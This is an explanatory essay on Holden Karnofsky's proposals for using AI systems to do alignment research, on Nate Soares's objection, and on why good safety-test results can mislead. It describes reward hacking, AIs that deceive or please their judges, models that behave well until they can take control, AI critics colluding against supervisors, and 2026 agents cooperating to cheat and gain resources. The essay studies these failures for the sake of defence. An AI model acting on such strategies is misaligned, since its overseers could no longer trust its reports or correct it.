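# Holden Karnofsky on using AI systems for alignment research and the risk of overconfidence

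## The situation Karnofsky asks readers to imagine

Between August 2022 and March 2023, Holden Karnofsky published a series of posts asking what a leading AI company should do if it learned that it could, within about a year, build AI powerful enough to change the world, but had no reliable method for aligning it. Aligning an AI means making it pursue what its developers intend. Karnofsky's answer relied heavily on AI systems themselves, which he hoped could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. He also distrusted this answer, because the same systems might produce safety results that look better than they are, and competition would give the company reasons to believe them.

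Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. He co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a big financial stake in its success, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He wrote the posts before he joined Anthropic, but his family already had a tie to the company.

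Three of Karnofsky's posts matter most here. The longest, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (29 August 2022), lists the methods a company could try and how each might fail. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (13 January 2023) is a fictional story of failure. *Success without dignity* (March 2023) argues that luck might prevent catastrophe even if the world is careless.

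Karnofsky's August post draws on long conversations with Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training method Karnofsky worries about in the posts; and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run consequences of advanced AI. Karnofsky credits Christiano and Shulman with a large part of the post's content and takes his background assumptions from an essay by Cotra.

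### Nearcasting

Karnofsky writes about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale, for example by automating most scientific research. He found it almost impossible to give practical advice because nobody knows when such AI will arrive or what the world will look like by then. The same action can help or do harm depending on which theory of the future is right. Speeding up a careful company, for instance, seems wise if the main danger is a reckless rival, but not if the main danger is moving too fast.

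To get around this, Karnofsky used a method he called nearcasting, which he introduced in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), four days before the main post. A nearcast answers strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, perhaps soon and through current techniques. He took the name from "nowcasting", in which an election forecaster, for example, estimates who would win if the vote were held today. That is easier than predicting who will win in November, and the answer is a useful place to start. Elsewhere he compared nearcasting to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

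Ease was one of Karnofsky's reasons for nearcasting. Another was that if transformative AI comes soon, people will have very little time to think once events begin, so thinking done beforehand is most valuable in the worlds a nearcast describes. He also hoped that people would repeat the exercise every so often and learn from how their conclusions changed. He acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later.

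Karnofsky's scenario implies a very abrupt change, because the world still looks ordinary when transformative AI is only a year away. He expected a transition that was fast by most people's standards, but not that fast, and he named this as a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. Cotra says much the same of her own version, in which a single model learns nearly everything in one enormous training run. She thought a slower path with many specialised models was more likely. Neither thought their scenario was the most probable one, but they analysed it because they could describe it in enough detail to argue about.

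### Magma and its head start

The company in the scenario is Magma, a fictional firm that Karnofsky borrowed from Cotra. Magma leads the field, and its managers have good reason to think they can develop transformative AI within a year, using methods close to those AI companies already use. Magma can spend between 6 months and 2 years on special safety measures before there is much chance that somebody else deploys transformative AI.

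The scenario depends heavily on that second figure. With no head start, every month Magma spent on safety would put a competitor in the lead and there would be little to plan, while with ten years Magma could wait for the science to mature. Karnofsky says a gap of this size might exist because Magma is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its nearest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Neither is guaranteed, and a reader who thinks that the leading companies are nearly level, with at least one of them in a hurry, should consider the scenario optimistic.

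Much else stays as it was in 2022. AI products have multiplied and may have had a substantial economic effect, but they have not yet automated research from end to end or pushed world economic growth above 30% a year. Developers know that a model performs well on its tasks, but they still know little about how it works internally. Karnofsky follows a single company for convenience and says he would give other leading developers largely the same advice.

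### Training on human feedback

The danger in the scenario comes from how Magma trains its systems. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks" and describes it roughly as follows:

1. Engineers train a neural network to predict what comes next in very large collections of text, video and other data.
2. They train it to imitate what a person would do in a given situation, so that it behaves sensibly at a computer instead of pressing random keys.
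3. They set it tasks of many kinds, such as solving mathematical puzzles, writing software, answering questions and giving business advice.
4. A supervisor scores each attempt.
5. An algorithm adjusts the network so that behaviour like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and the cycle repeats over a great many tasks.

Each ingredient already existed when she wrote. What Magma adds is scale, and harder and more varied tasks.

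In step 4, Karnofsky uses "supervisor" to mean whatever human-controlled system finally decides the scores. It need not be one person, and it may combine human judgement with automatic tests. A supervisor can reward only what it can detect, so work that only looks good to it gets the same score as good work.

His main illustration is a programming task. A person describes in ordinary language what a program should do, an AI system writes the code, and the supervisor reads it and runs tests. The code appears to work, but it also quietly corrupts the development environment, the software setting in which the program runs, so that the program seems to perform better than it does. If the supervisor misses this, the score goes up, and the next adjustment makes the system more inclined to look for exploits that its supervisor will not notice, which the engineers never wanted.

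A physical version of the error had already happened when researchers trained a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Through trial and error, it found a gap in what its judges could see, without needing to understand them. Karnofsky retells the case in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

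The argument becomes more general with more capable systems. A system that answers questions might learn to get good ratings by answering honestly, accurately and helpfully. Or it might learn to work out what the judge believes and give the answer the judge will think correct. The two rules produce different answers only where the judge is mistaken. If the judge holds false beliefs about 3 questions in every 100, the honest system gets 97 good ratings and the judge-pleasing system gets 100, so training pushes slightly but steadily towards pleasing the judge. Having a panel look harder at every hundredth answer does not remove the problem, because a capable enough system can learn what satisfies the panel. Employers face a similar difficulty, since they want to reward work that helps the company but can reward only work that seems to help.

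One objection is that honesty is the simpler rule, and that a system has little reason to learn a complicated one for three extra points. Karnofsky answers that "telling the truth" is not so simple when questions involve values and judgement calls, and that for a very capable system even a small gain may be worth the complication. This step is weaker than the one before it, because it assumes that advanced systems will learn whatever rule scores best, however intricate, and the robot's trick does not show that they will. Cotra had heard arguments that training might naturally favour honest strategies, but did not find them convincing. She thought it dangerous to rely on a training process being powerful enough to transform the world yet imperfect in just the way that would suit its developers.

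### Playing the training game

Cotra calls the behaviour she fears "playing the training game". Her fictional model, Alex, makes its conduct look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers, including on every safety measure, while knowingly disregarding what they want whenever that would earn more reward. Alex can do this because it can plan and has what Cotra calls situational awareness, meaning that it understands it is a machine-learning model in training and knows a good deal about the people who score it. She expected any system able to automate AI research to have both abilities, since the research requires them.

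She asks readers to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. Modern supervisors presumably have blind spots too, and Alex would learn to work around those.

Cotra grants that flattery and white lies of this sort would do limited harm inside a laboratory, and people do the same to teachers and employers every day. She worries about what happens once Magma puts many copies of Alex to work in the world, where supervisors understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Alex would have behaved well in training as a way to get reward or reach some other aim, and a system with a real chance of taking control might find a better way. Karnofsky uses "aim" in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate, by picking the moves most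 likely to lead there. He does not mean anything like human desire or malice.

Ordinary correction may therefore not be enough. A developer that punishes every bad act it catches, and trusts the system once the bad acts stop, could end up with either an honest system or one that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed.

Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not under three assumptions: that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce transformative AI, and that companies take only basic and obvious safety measures. Karnofsky kept the training method but dropped the last assumption, because he was asking what Magma could achieve if it tried hard. For the nearcast, he also assumed the danger was real, without claiming to be confident that it was. Some people he knew thought AI systems were unlikely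 to play the training game. He disagreed, but said that if they were right, the situation would look pretty good almost regardless of everything else.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky uses the term "action risk" for the risk that Magma causes a catastrophe by going ahead. In this scenario, the company trains very powerful systems and uses them to make money or cure cancer, but the systems turn out to have aims that nobody intended. Free access to the internet might be all they need to cause a catastrophe. They could exploit security holes, copy themselves until their numbers rivalled the human population, and persuade or trick people into helping them.

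Inaction risk is the opposite danger, that Magma's leaders decide not to build anything that powerful and a less careful developer builds it instead. The same catastrophe might still happen, or become more likely. The one-line summary of *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky's December 2022 post for general readers, describes the dilemma as a choice between moving too fast and leaving development to someone less cautious.

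Any company that wants to keep building can use this reasoning, and if every company does, they create the race that each one fears. Karnofsky warned elsewhere in the series that a developer may be biased towards thinking the world would be better off if it acts first. How much weight inaction risk deserves depends on what the other developers would do, and he became more pessimistic about that. In August 2022 he saw a solid hope that all the leading companies would invest heavily in safety and accept significant delays. Three years later, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that too many of them had no wish to slow down, and that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. By then he worked for one of the competitors, which is a reason to check the claim against how companies behave rather than take his word for it.

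He gave no overall estimate of Magma's chances, though he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. Two readers who extended the exercise did give estimates. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, Eli gives Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe and Charlotte gives it 56%. They also estimated how much a twofold change in the effort spent on reducing the risk would change it in relative terms, and their central estimates were only 3% and 0.4%. Karnofsky concluded that taking the risk more seriously would probably reduce it. The two readers' figures are guesses, but they suggest that someone can accept his whole scenario and still doubt that extra effort of the ordinary kind would reduce the risk much.

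Help from AI systems is attractive to a company caught between the two risks because it could lower both. Powerful and reasonably safe systems could find and patch the security holes that a dangerous AI would exploit, help governments monitor one another's AI projects, or work out proposals for slowing the race. They could also do alignment research. Better alignment methods would make Magma's next system less dangerous, and Magma could share them with competitors to make their systems less dangerous too. Karnofsky thought a big enough success in alignment research could effectively eliminate action risk and substantially reduce inaction risk.

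The time limit makes using AI systems for this research more appealing. Human researchers had not solved the problem in the years before the scenario begins, and Magma has at most two more years. AI systems might do far more work in that time than its staff could, and they would get better at safety research as the systems they had to make safe became more powerful. But they would also be products of the same training, scored by the same fallible supervisors. Magma needs a way to tell whether their work is sound before using it, and Karnofsky's main proposal was to have varied AI systems check one another.

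## How AI systems would help align stronger ones, and Soares's objection

Karnofsky's checks between AI systems belong to a longer sequence, in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. Karnofsky thought that many people who expect alignment to succeed have this sequence in mind. With details from the rest of his August post, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Magma trains AI systems that are, taken together, slightly more capable than people.
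2. It makes them safe enough to use and tests whether it has succeeded.
3. It sets them to work on alignment research and on supervising other systems.
4. With their help it trains slightly stronger systems, then returns to step 2.

A big jump in ability would break the sequence. Karnofsky thought none of his measures would rescue Magma if a new system could fool every judge and distinguish every test from a real opportunity. Optimists reply that nobody has to use the strongest system available. Even if Magma discovered an extremely powerful algorithm overnight, the company could run it on little computing power and get something only slightly better than the systems it already trusts. Karnofsky found this plausible and did not know the counter-argument. However, a competitor with the same algorithm might use more computing power.

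*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, criticises the idea but says it is now a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an optimistic version in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because human researchers can still follow the work of a system at about their own level.

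Safe AI systems could do alignment research, which could lower both action risk and inaction risk. They could also demonstrate what goes wrong in unsafe systems, which might persuade other companies and governments to slow down. Defensive uses, such as patching security holes, mostly gain time. Karnofsky says these uses work only if Magma's safe systems and the people behind them are at least as powerful as the systems that less careful developers release, which keep getting more powerful.

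### Honesty, corrigibility and legibility

Ideally, Magma's systems would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what the systems were doing and why. Karnofsky called this value alignment. He saw no clear way to train for it, partly because people do not know what they would want if they understood far more, so he listed narrower properties that might be easier to train.

Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. Magma could ask whether a given plan would leave a particular person safe, informed and free from manipulation, and reject the plan if the answer was no. Corrigibility means letting people alter the system or shut it down.

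Legibility means helping people understand the system's reasoning. Karnofsky imagines asking for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. One system returns baffling software and detailed instructions for factory workers, and its only justification is that its past instructions have worked. A legible system explains the engineering so well that a team could work out the rest.

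A system can earn the same reward by imitating any of these properties as by having it. For example, a system trained to be honest may learn to please its judge instead, and one trained to accept shutdown may do so only while resistance would fail. Karnofsky knew of no method that clearly trains the real property, but he suggested training for all the properties anyway, as judged by the most sophisticated supervisor available.

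### Limited systems and interpretability

Magma can also deliberately limit some systems. A system that has little information about its own situation and solves one narrow problem has fewer ways to cause trouble. A myopic system, which pursues only immediate results and not outcomes even hours later, has little reason to behave well now so that it can misbehave in the future. Karnofsky doubted that limited systems could do everything Magma needed, but he thought they could help monitor stronger ones.

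Another kind of limit is process-based training, in which a system writes a plan and people reward it if the plan makes sense to them, rarely or never considering whether it works in practice. In Karnofsky's programming example, tampering with the development environment would no longer raise the system's score. The system could cheat only by misleading the people who read its plan, and Magma can guard that much simpler process more easily. The drawback is that people may reward a plan that reads well but fails, or reject a good plan because they do not understand it.

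Interpretability research tries to read a system's reasoning from its internal state. Karnofsky thought it might be more useful for testing than for training. If Magma rewards internal states that look honest during training, it may teach the system to disguise them. Tests are more likely to expose a problem if Magma hasn't also used the method in training. At best, researchers would translate a whole network into readable code and edit its aims directly. Karnofsky expected something between that and no progress.

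### AI checks and balances

Magma can use several kinds of AI system to check one another. Some would flag deception and explain it to people. Others would search for inputs that make a system misbehave, look for security holes, or re-examine old work that had passed as safe. Karnofsky hoped that alignment effort would then grow along with the abilities of the systems that needed checking.

Karnofsky argued that a critic could notice a superhuman AI's deception if it had whatever unusual ability the deceiver used, even if it were no better than people at everything else. If an AI sees a way to mislead people that no person would notice, a critic that thinks in a similar way may see it too. But the critic must also report what it sees, and a system similar enough to spot the trick may have similar aims.

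One of the three pitfalls Karnofsky named is that people may be unable to judge disputes between AIs. When one AI accuses another of deception, a person must decide which to believe until Magma has a system it trusts to do so. This is easy if one AI claims to have found an input that makes another misbehave, because engineers can try the input. In other cases, the subject may be too hard for people to follow, or the false argument may be more persuasive.

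His countermeasure is to give the critics different jobs and penalties. Magma could ask one to make the best case that a system is deceptive and another to judge whether it is. It could penalise some critics heavily for false alarms and others for missing problems. A single warning from a critic that almost never raises a false alarm might then be enough to stop a project, even if nobody can follow the argument. Less reliable critics would still help in large numbers, since Magma could be more careful when more of them object. If people are overwhelmed by disputes they cannot settle, that is also good evidence of a serious problem.

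Another pitfall is that AIs may cooperate against their supervisors. An AI critic might notice a deception and stay silent because it shares the deceiver's goal or expects to benefit if AI systems take control. Karnofsky took this more seriously for more advanced systems, since people also make secret deals and sacrifice themselves for causes. He called it a major open question whether such cooperation would defeat the checks.

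The countermeasure is to use systems with different abilities, information and incentives, which would find it harder to predict one another and coordinate. Magma could include a weaker system that it has strong reason to trust. Even critics that were cooperating would probably report some real security flaws to earn their rewards. Karnofsky also thought that a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile. Two readers who extended his exercise were not convinced. They argued that a supervisor must also distinguish deception that is easy to catch from deception that is harder to catch, and must punish honest behaviour only very rarely. They were also more pessimistic than he was about judging debates between AIs, because they saw little theoretical reason to expect such debates to favour the truth.

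The remaining pitfall is that people may judge disputes well and critics may report honestly for several generations, but only until the systems can do and see things that people cannot. A single period in which AIs manage to corrupt their own training could be enough to make the approach fail. Karnofsky's main protection is to keep each step small, so that an untrusted system is never far stronger than the trusted ones around it. Magma might also forbid systems from building their own successors when it is not confident it could supervise the result. These measures make a late failure less likely, but success in earlier rounds would not prove that the next one is safe.

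*Response to Holden's alignment plan* (2022) objects that human institutions already use similar methods on people. They look into people's motives, restrict what they may do and set up boards to review decisions, yet they keep developing powerful technologies in ways that increase the risk of global catastrophe. The essay therefore calls for a theory of what makes a system trustworthy before anyone builds AI systems on the same pattern. A commenter replied that engineers can train AIs in ways that nobody can train employees, and that few institutions were designed to protect humanity. The reply seems right but incomplete. The essay judges checks and balances by the total effect of every institution in the world, which is a very harsh test. But Magma is a human institution too, and people there would decide how seriously to take a warning.

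### Decisive methods

Even if checks and balances work, a misaligned AI holds back only because it does not expect to succeed. Karnofsky wanted the sequence to end with what he called "decisive" alignment, meaning systems that pose no threat even without those checks. He hoped that capable AI systems would discover how to build such systems.

If decisive methods do not exist, or if only extraordinarily capable systems can find them, Magma must go through many rounds, and the balance could fail in any of them. Karnofsky gives no numbers, but even small risks would add up. For example, if each round carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 20 rounds would be about 67% (0.98^20). Real risks would not be independent, and they might fall as methods improve or rise as the systems become harder to understand.

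Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes Sequent, a new alignment research organisation looking for stronger guarantees of safety. Sequent thinks AI companies' experimental work is unlikely to give anyone confidence before the companies train a superintelligence. It would ideally have a theoretical proof of safety first, but expects to settle for much less.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, thought the sequence would run into trouble as soon as the AI became useful enough. Soares commented on some of Karnofsky's drafts in late 2022, and the two then argued about it over Slack. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) summarises the exchange, and Soares reviewed the summary in full.

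Karnofsky and Soares agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, pursues "convergent instrumental subgoals", and does not reliably avoid obviously dangerous acts. Such subgoals are aims, like gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal. Both men also thought that if companies rewarded AI systems mainly for results and pushed them to do things people could not, the companies would probably create this kind of AI.

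Karnofsky therefore proposed a much gentler training process for them to debate. Engineers train a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to predict text until it can do a top alignment researcher's work. About ten rounds of reinforcement learning (training by reward) then teach it to act exactly as one researcher, Alice, would. They agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. If this process had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would consider it realistically possible that the first powerful systems would be safe by luck. If the chance were 10% or less, he would think Magma needed a major advance.

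Soares thought the process would very probably fail, for these reasons:

1. Research that makes real progress requires insights far beyond anything in the training data.
2. To reach them, an AI must acquire habits that serve convergent subgoals, such as removing obstacles, keeping its options open and rethinking what it is trying to achieve.
3. It is much harder for an AI to learn to avoid dangerous acts reliably in unfamiliar situations than to learn these habits.
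4. The AI will therefore become capable enough to be dangerous before it becomes reliable enough to be safe.

Alice's work shows why useful research might need such habits. A model can learn by shallow imitation that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she starts on another. Once she has examined them all, she must decide what to do next, and the model has no close example to copy. It might start again on the first neuron unless it had the habits, which would lead it to work out the purpose of the research and find another way to pursue it. Soares feared that a model able to do this would also reconsider its own goals and might settle on ones nobody intended.

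He had several reasons for thinking that restraint is harder to learn. Human writing is full of people overcoming obstacles, but it has few examples of people who could have taken over the world and chose not to. Alice's decency is also weak evidence of her values. Even if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she would not murder people for their money, because that would be a poor way to get paperclips. So a model could predict her behaviour without learning what she cares about. And an AI that is bad at gaining resources can notice and improve, but nothing similar would lead it to fix a flaw in its restraint.

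Soares made a related argument in his comments on one of Karnofsky's drafts. He argued that deceiving people would sometimes help an AI reach its aims, and that a capable AI can discover this. He compared hiding this fact from an AI to training one not to notice that the Earth is round. Flat-Earth writings might fool a weak system, but a stronger one will learn trigonometry, compare the shadows in two Egyptian cities and work out the truth. Engineers cannot remove the trigonometry without ruining the system. They could instead train it never to use the fact, but he expected the system to find new ways of looking at the problem that the training did not cover.

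### Where Karnofsky disagreed

Karnofsky rejected the claim that useful research requires so much goal-directed reflection. He thought an AI could be "dumb in many ways", seldom reconsider its goals, and still do excellent alignment research. He also thought a realistic amount of training might teach an AI to avoid obviously dangerous acts, since this is much less demanding than sharing human values. But he considered the disagreement about research more important, because if Soares were right about it, the AI would have to go so far beyond its training that Karnofsky would find it much less plausible that it would reliably avoid such acts.

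Neither man had much evidence. Soares, who was about 85% confident, had tried to imagine in detail how such training would go and kept finding ways it could go wrong. Karnofsky relied on his own view of how creative work happens and on conversations with machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, who he believed had understood and rejected Soares's intuition. He was very unsure about that judgement. But he came away thinking that alignment could be very hard in a way he had not considered before.

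One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, recognised the habit that worried Soares. After spending several weeks trying to prove a result and finding it was false, the commenter asked why it had seemed worth proving and how else to get the same benefit. An AI that treats its instructions this way will tend to find loopholes. The commenter still gave Soares's argument less weight, because finding good partial models seemed a bigger part of research than letting go of bad ones, but called Karnofsky's example training process "pretty doomed" because it could fail in many other ways.

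A later reviewer of the *Discussion* thought neither side had a decisive case but was more worried by Karnofsky's position. A very accurate imitation of a person might abuse great power, as many people would, while a poor one might be safe only because it was too limited to be useful. The reviewer was not sure that an imitation of intermediate accuracy could be both useful and safe.

The two men also discussed what would change their minds. Karnofsky suggested that Soares should move towards Karnofsky's view if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 did very useful alignment research while still seeming foolish in important ways, and everyone was still alive. At a minimum, an AI would have to be the main contributor to a paper that seriously grappled with the problem and was comparable with the weaker entries on a list of respected alignment work. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's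 view if AIs were often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no alignment research of that kind. Soares agreed that a clear signal was possible but was less optimistic about getting one, because he considered much existing alignment work hopeless. Karnofsky could not suggest a similar test for restraint, because the hard part appears only in very unusual situations.

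### What AI research in 2026 says about the dispute

In his August 2022 post, Karnofsky used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of a text that researchers could not yet show to a model because nobody had one. Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A few months earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each, according to Willison (2026). AI systems can clearly go beyond what people already know. This doesn't count against Soares, who never claimed that they could only recombine old work.

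Mathematics also lacks much of what worried him. Someone else chose these problems, and a computer can check the answers, so the AI had much less need to reconsider what it was trying to achieve. In a February roundup of scientific news, Anthropic (2026) said that tests of AI would have to move from solving problems to choosing them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that many tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) likewise expects experiments and formally checkable work to be easier to automate than conceptual work. The mathematical results arguably meet the part of Karnofsky's test about impressive science, so more now depends on whether AIs can do comparable alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic began to study this directly with an experiment on automated alignment researchers.

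The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 gives Soares some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that cooperated that summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, the kinds of subgoals Soares had warned about. But companies now use far more reinforcement learning than Karnofsky's ten rounds, and he and Soares had already agreed that rewarding AI systems for results could produce such behaviour. The agents' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about whether Karnofsky's gentler process would work, though it suggests that companies are not using that process.

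Strength in mathematics also does not guarantee useful help with safety. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which Magma would most need its systems to do well.

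## Why good safety results could be misleading

Magma has to test each generation of AI before relying on it, so Karnofsky's plan depends on how good the tests are. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he wished that testing AI were like testing cars. Engineers crash a few cars and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident. Test drives on quiet roads reveal most steering faults, and any fault that gets through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He gave four reasons why an AI company would learn much less from a good result.

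### Four problems with testing

When a company changes its training and then notices fewer deceptive acts, it can't tell from this alone whether the AI has become more honest, better at deceiving people, or better at working out when they would catch it. Karnofsky calls this the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while officials disqualified many of his competitors for doping. More than five years after Armstrong's last win, an investigation found that he had used drugs too and had run a very sophisticated operation to hide it.

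The "King Lear problem" can arise even if the AI never misbehaved in testing. Shakespeare's king hands his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding and despise him once he has given up power. An AI might likewise behave well while people can retrain it or shut it down, and stop when it has a chance to take control permanently. Nobody can test this properly, because a real test would mean giving the AI that chance. A company could simulate the chance and penalise the AI for taking it, but a capable AI might recognise the simulation.

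The "lab mice problem" is that researchers may have to study systems too weak to show the behaviour they fear, like doctors who can experiment only on mice. In 2022, it was unclear whether AI systems could learn to manipulate their supervisors, even if someone tried to teach them. Karnofsky expected this to change as systems improved, but he worried that by then companies would be moving too fast to learn much. He wanted researchers to deliberately train some AIs to deceive while the danger was still small.

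Researchers now have plenty of real cheating to study, so this problem has eased, but it remains because the systems that matter most are always the next ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

Karnofsky compared preparing for AIs far more capable than people to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such AIs might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless. They might rearrange their own internal states to mislead interpretability researchers, or reason with concepts that people could not learn in centuries. Safety methods that had worked until then could fail without any visible sign. He did not think anyone should be confident either way about whether this would happen.

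A full solution to the Lance Armstrong problem would also help with the King Lear problem, because a company could ask an AI whether it would seize power and believe the answer. It would help less with the other two problems, which concern systems that do not exist yet when the company runs its tests.

### The safety chart

Karnofsky's story of failure shows how a company could collect good safety results for years and still be wrong. It begins with customer-service AIs that give false information, insult people or explain how to break the law. Companies set up situations where the AIs might do these things, penalise the bad answers and reward better ones. These problems become much rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety.

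Later in the story, AIs do much of the world's research, including research on AI. Some of them fake data in reports on new algorithms to show an improvement, and developers use the algorithms for a while before discovering that nothing has improved. Other AIs, told to make money, break into bank accounts. Others manipulate the people who train them. The companies respond as they did before, by training against the bad behaviour and simulating more situations where it might occur, and recorded incidents fall again.

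But in the story the AIs have learned to avoid getting caught. Because companies penalise fraud even when they discover it long afterwards, an AI does better by considering whether anyone will ever find out than whether its work looks good today. An AI that used to steal at every opportunity now waits for a chance to steal without being traced. It may even wait for a chance to end human control, after which nobody could penalise it. Karnofsky presents this only as a possibility. The same penalties might instead teach the AIs not to steal.

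Two people at a leading company argue about a chart of safety incidents. One points out that incidents have become extremely rare, and that the more powerful systems have the fewest. In their view, if the trend continues, a big enough model should almost never have one. The other replies that the AIs could be getting cleverer and more patient, and so better at hiding what they do. The company's interpretability team had spent about a week studying an AI that stole money, but the team could not explain the theft.

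The chart cannot settle the argument, because the number of recorded incidents depends on both how many occur and what share people detect. Ten recorded incidents could be half of 20 or 1% of 1,000. If stronger AIs are better at concealment, both speakers would expect recorded incidents to fall.

Real tests have the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. It estimated how many the monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. This check is sensible, but it cannot measure how often the monitor misses cheating that people would also miss.

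### How much a passed test should count

Karnofsky does not put numbers on this, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a company is 70% sure that an AI is safe, and that the alternative is an AI that conceals bad behaviour. A safe AI passes a certain test 95% of the time, and a concealing one passes it 90% of the time. If the AI passes, the probability that it is safe is:

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71

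The company has learned almost nothing, even though its AI passed a test that safe systems nearly always pass. If the concealing AI passed only 30% of the time, the same result would raise the company's confidence to 88%.

| Test | Safe AI passes | Concealing AI passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Harder to fool | 95% | 30% | 88% | 14% |

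A company therefore needs to know how often a dangerous system would pass its safety tests, which is much harder to find out than how often a safe one would. Two of Karnofsky's proposals can be read as ways to make a dangerous system less likely to pass.

One safeguard is to audit some answers at random. The supervisor judges most answers in the usual way, but for a few, people try extra hard to find the truth and give the AI an extra penalty if its answer was wrong but would otherwise have convinced them. The penalty has to be large. If a convincing lie earns one point and people audit 1% of answers, lying gains points on average unless the penalty is more than 99 points. If they audit 10%, the penalty needs to be more than 9 points. This assumes that the audit finds the truth. Karnofsky also noted that an AI that is honest only to avoid being caught in an audit could still turn on people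 once audits no longer matter.

The other proposal is to keep some interpretability tests out of training, because training against a test could raise a concealing AI's chance of passing it from 30% towards 90%. But even these tests can become less reliable if the company keeps discarding AIs that fail and trying again. If each concealing AI had an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

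### Would independent measurement prevent faked results?

A reader of the failure story thought that ordinary engineering would rule out much of it. When an AI proposes an algorithm, a separate program could run it on test cases and put the real figures directly in the report, so the AI could not fake them. An AI that predicts share prices does not need to be able to hack anything. And if an AI's plan for making money is to rob somebody, a person can read the plan and reject it.

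Karnofsky saw some hope in separating an AI's planning from its actions and measuring the results independently. But he expected companies to be tempted to skip these measures, because giving an AI a browser and telling it what to do is faster and simpler. While AIs are unreliable, companies need the checks to get useful work from them. As AIs become more general and reliable, removing each check speeds up the work, and the company never sees any harm from removing it.

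The reader doubted that harm would stay hidden, since a bank would notice if it were robbed. Karnofsky pointed to programmers who cut corners and to officials who appear loyal while they plot a coup. The reader thought these cases were very different, because a bug can go unnoticed by accident, while a plotter has to understand who might stop the plot and what to hide from them. Karnofsky thought AIs would probably gain this understanding as people gave them more ambitious tasks.

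The reader is right about the faked algorithms, because a program can measure whether an algorithm is faster, but no program can measure in the same way whether an AI would be safe with more power. Alignment research includes both kinds of question, and in August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on the measurable kind.

### Anthropic's August 2026 experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix 10 known alignment failures. The agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the score, shared its findings and tried again.

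The experiment used the kind of independent measurement that Karnofsky's reader wanted. For each failure, a separate program scored the trained models on three to five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the agents never saw the questions. Before each training run, another copy of Claude read the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

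Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

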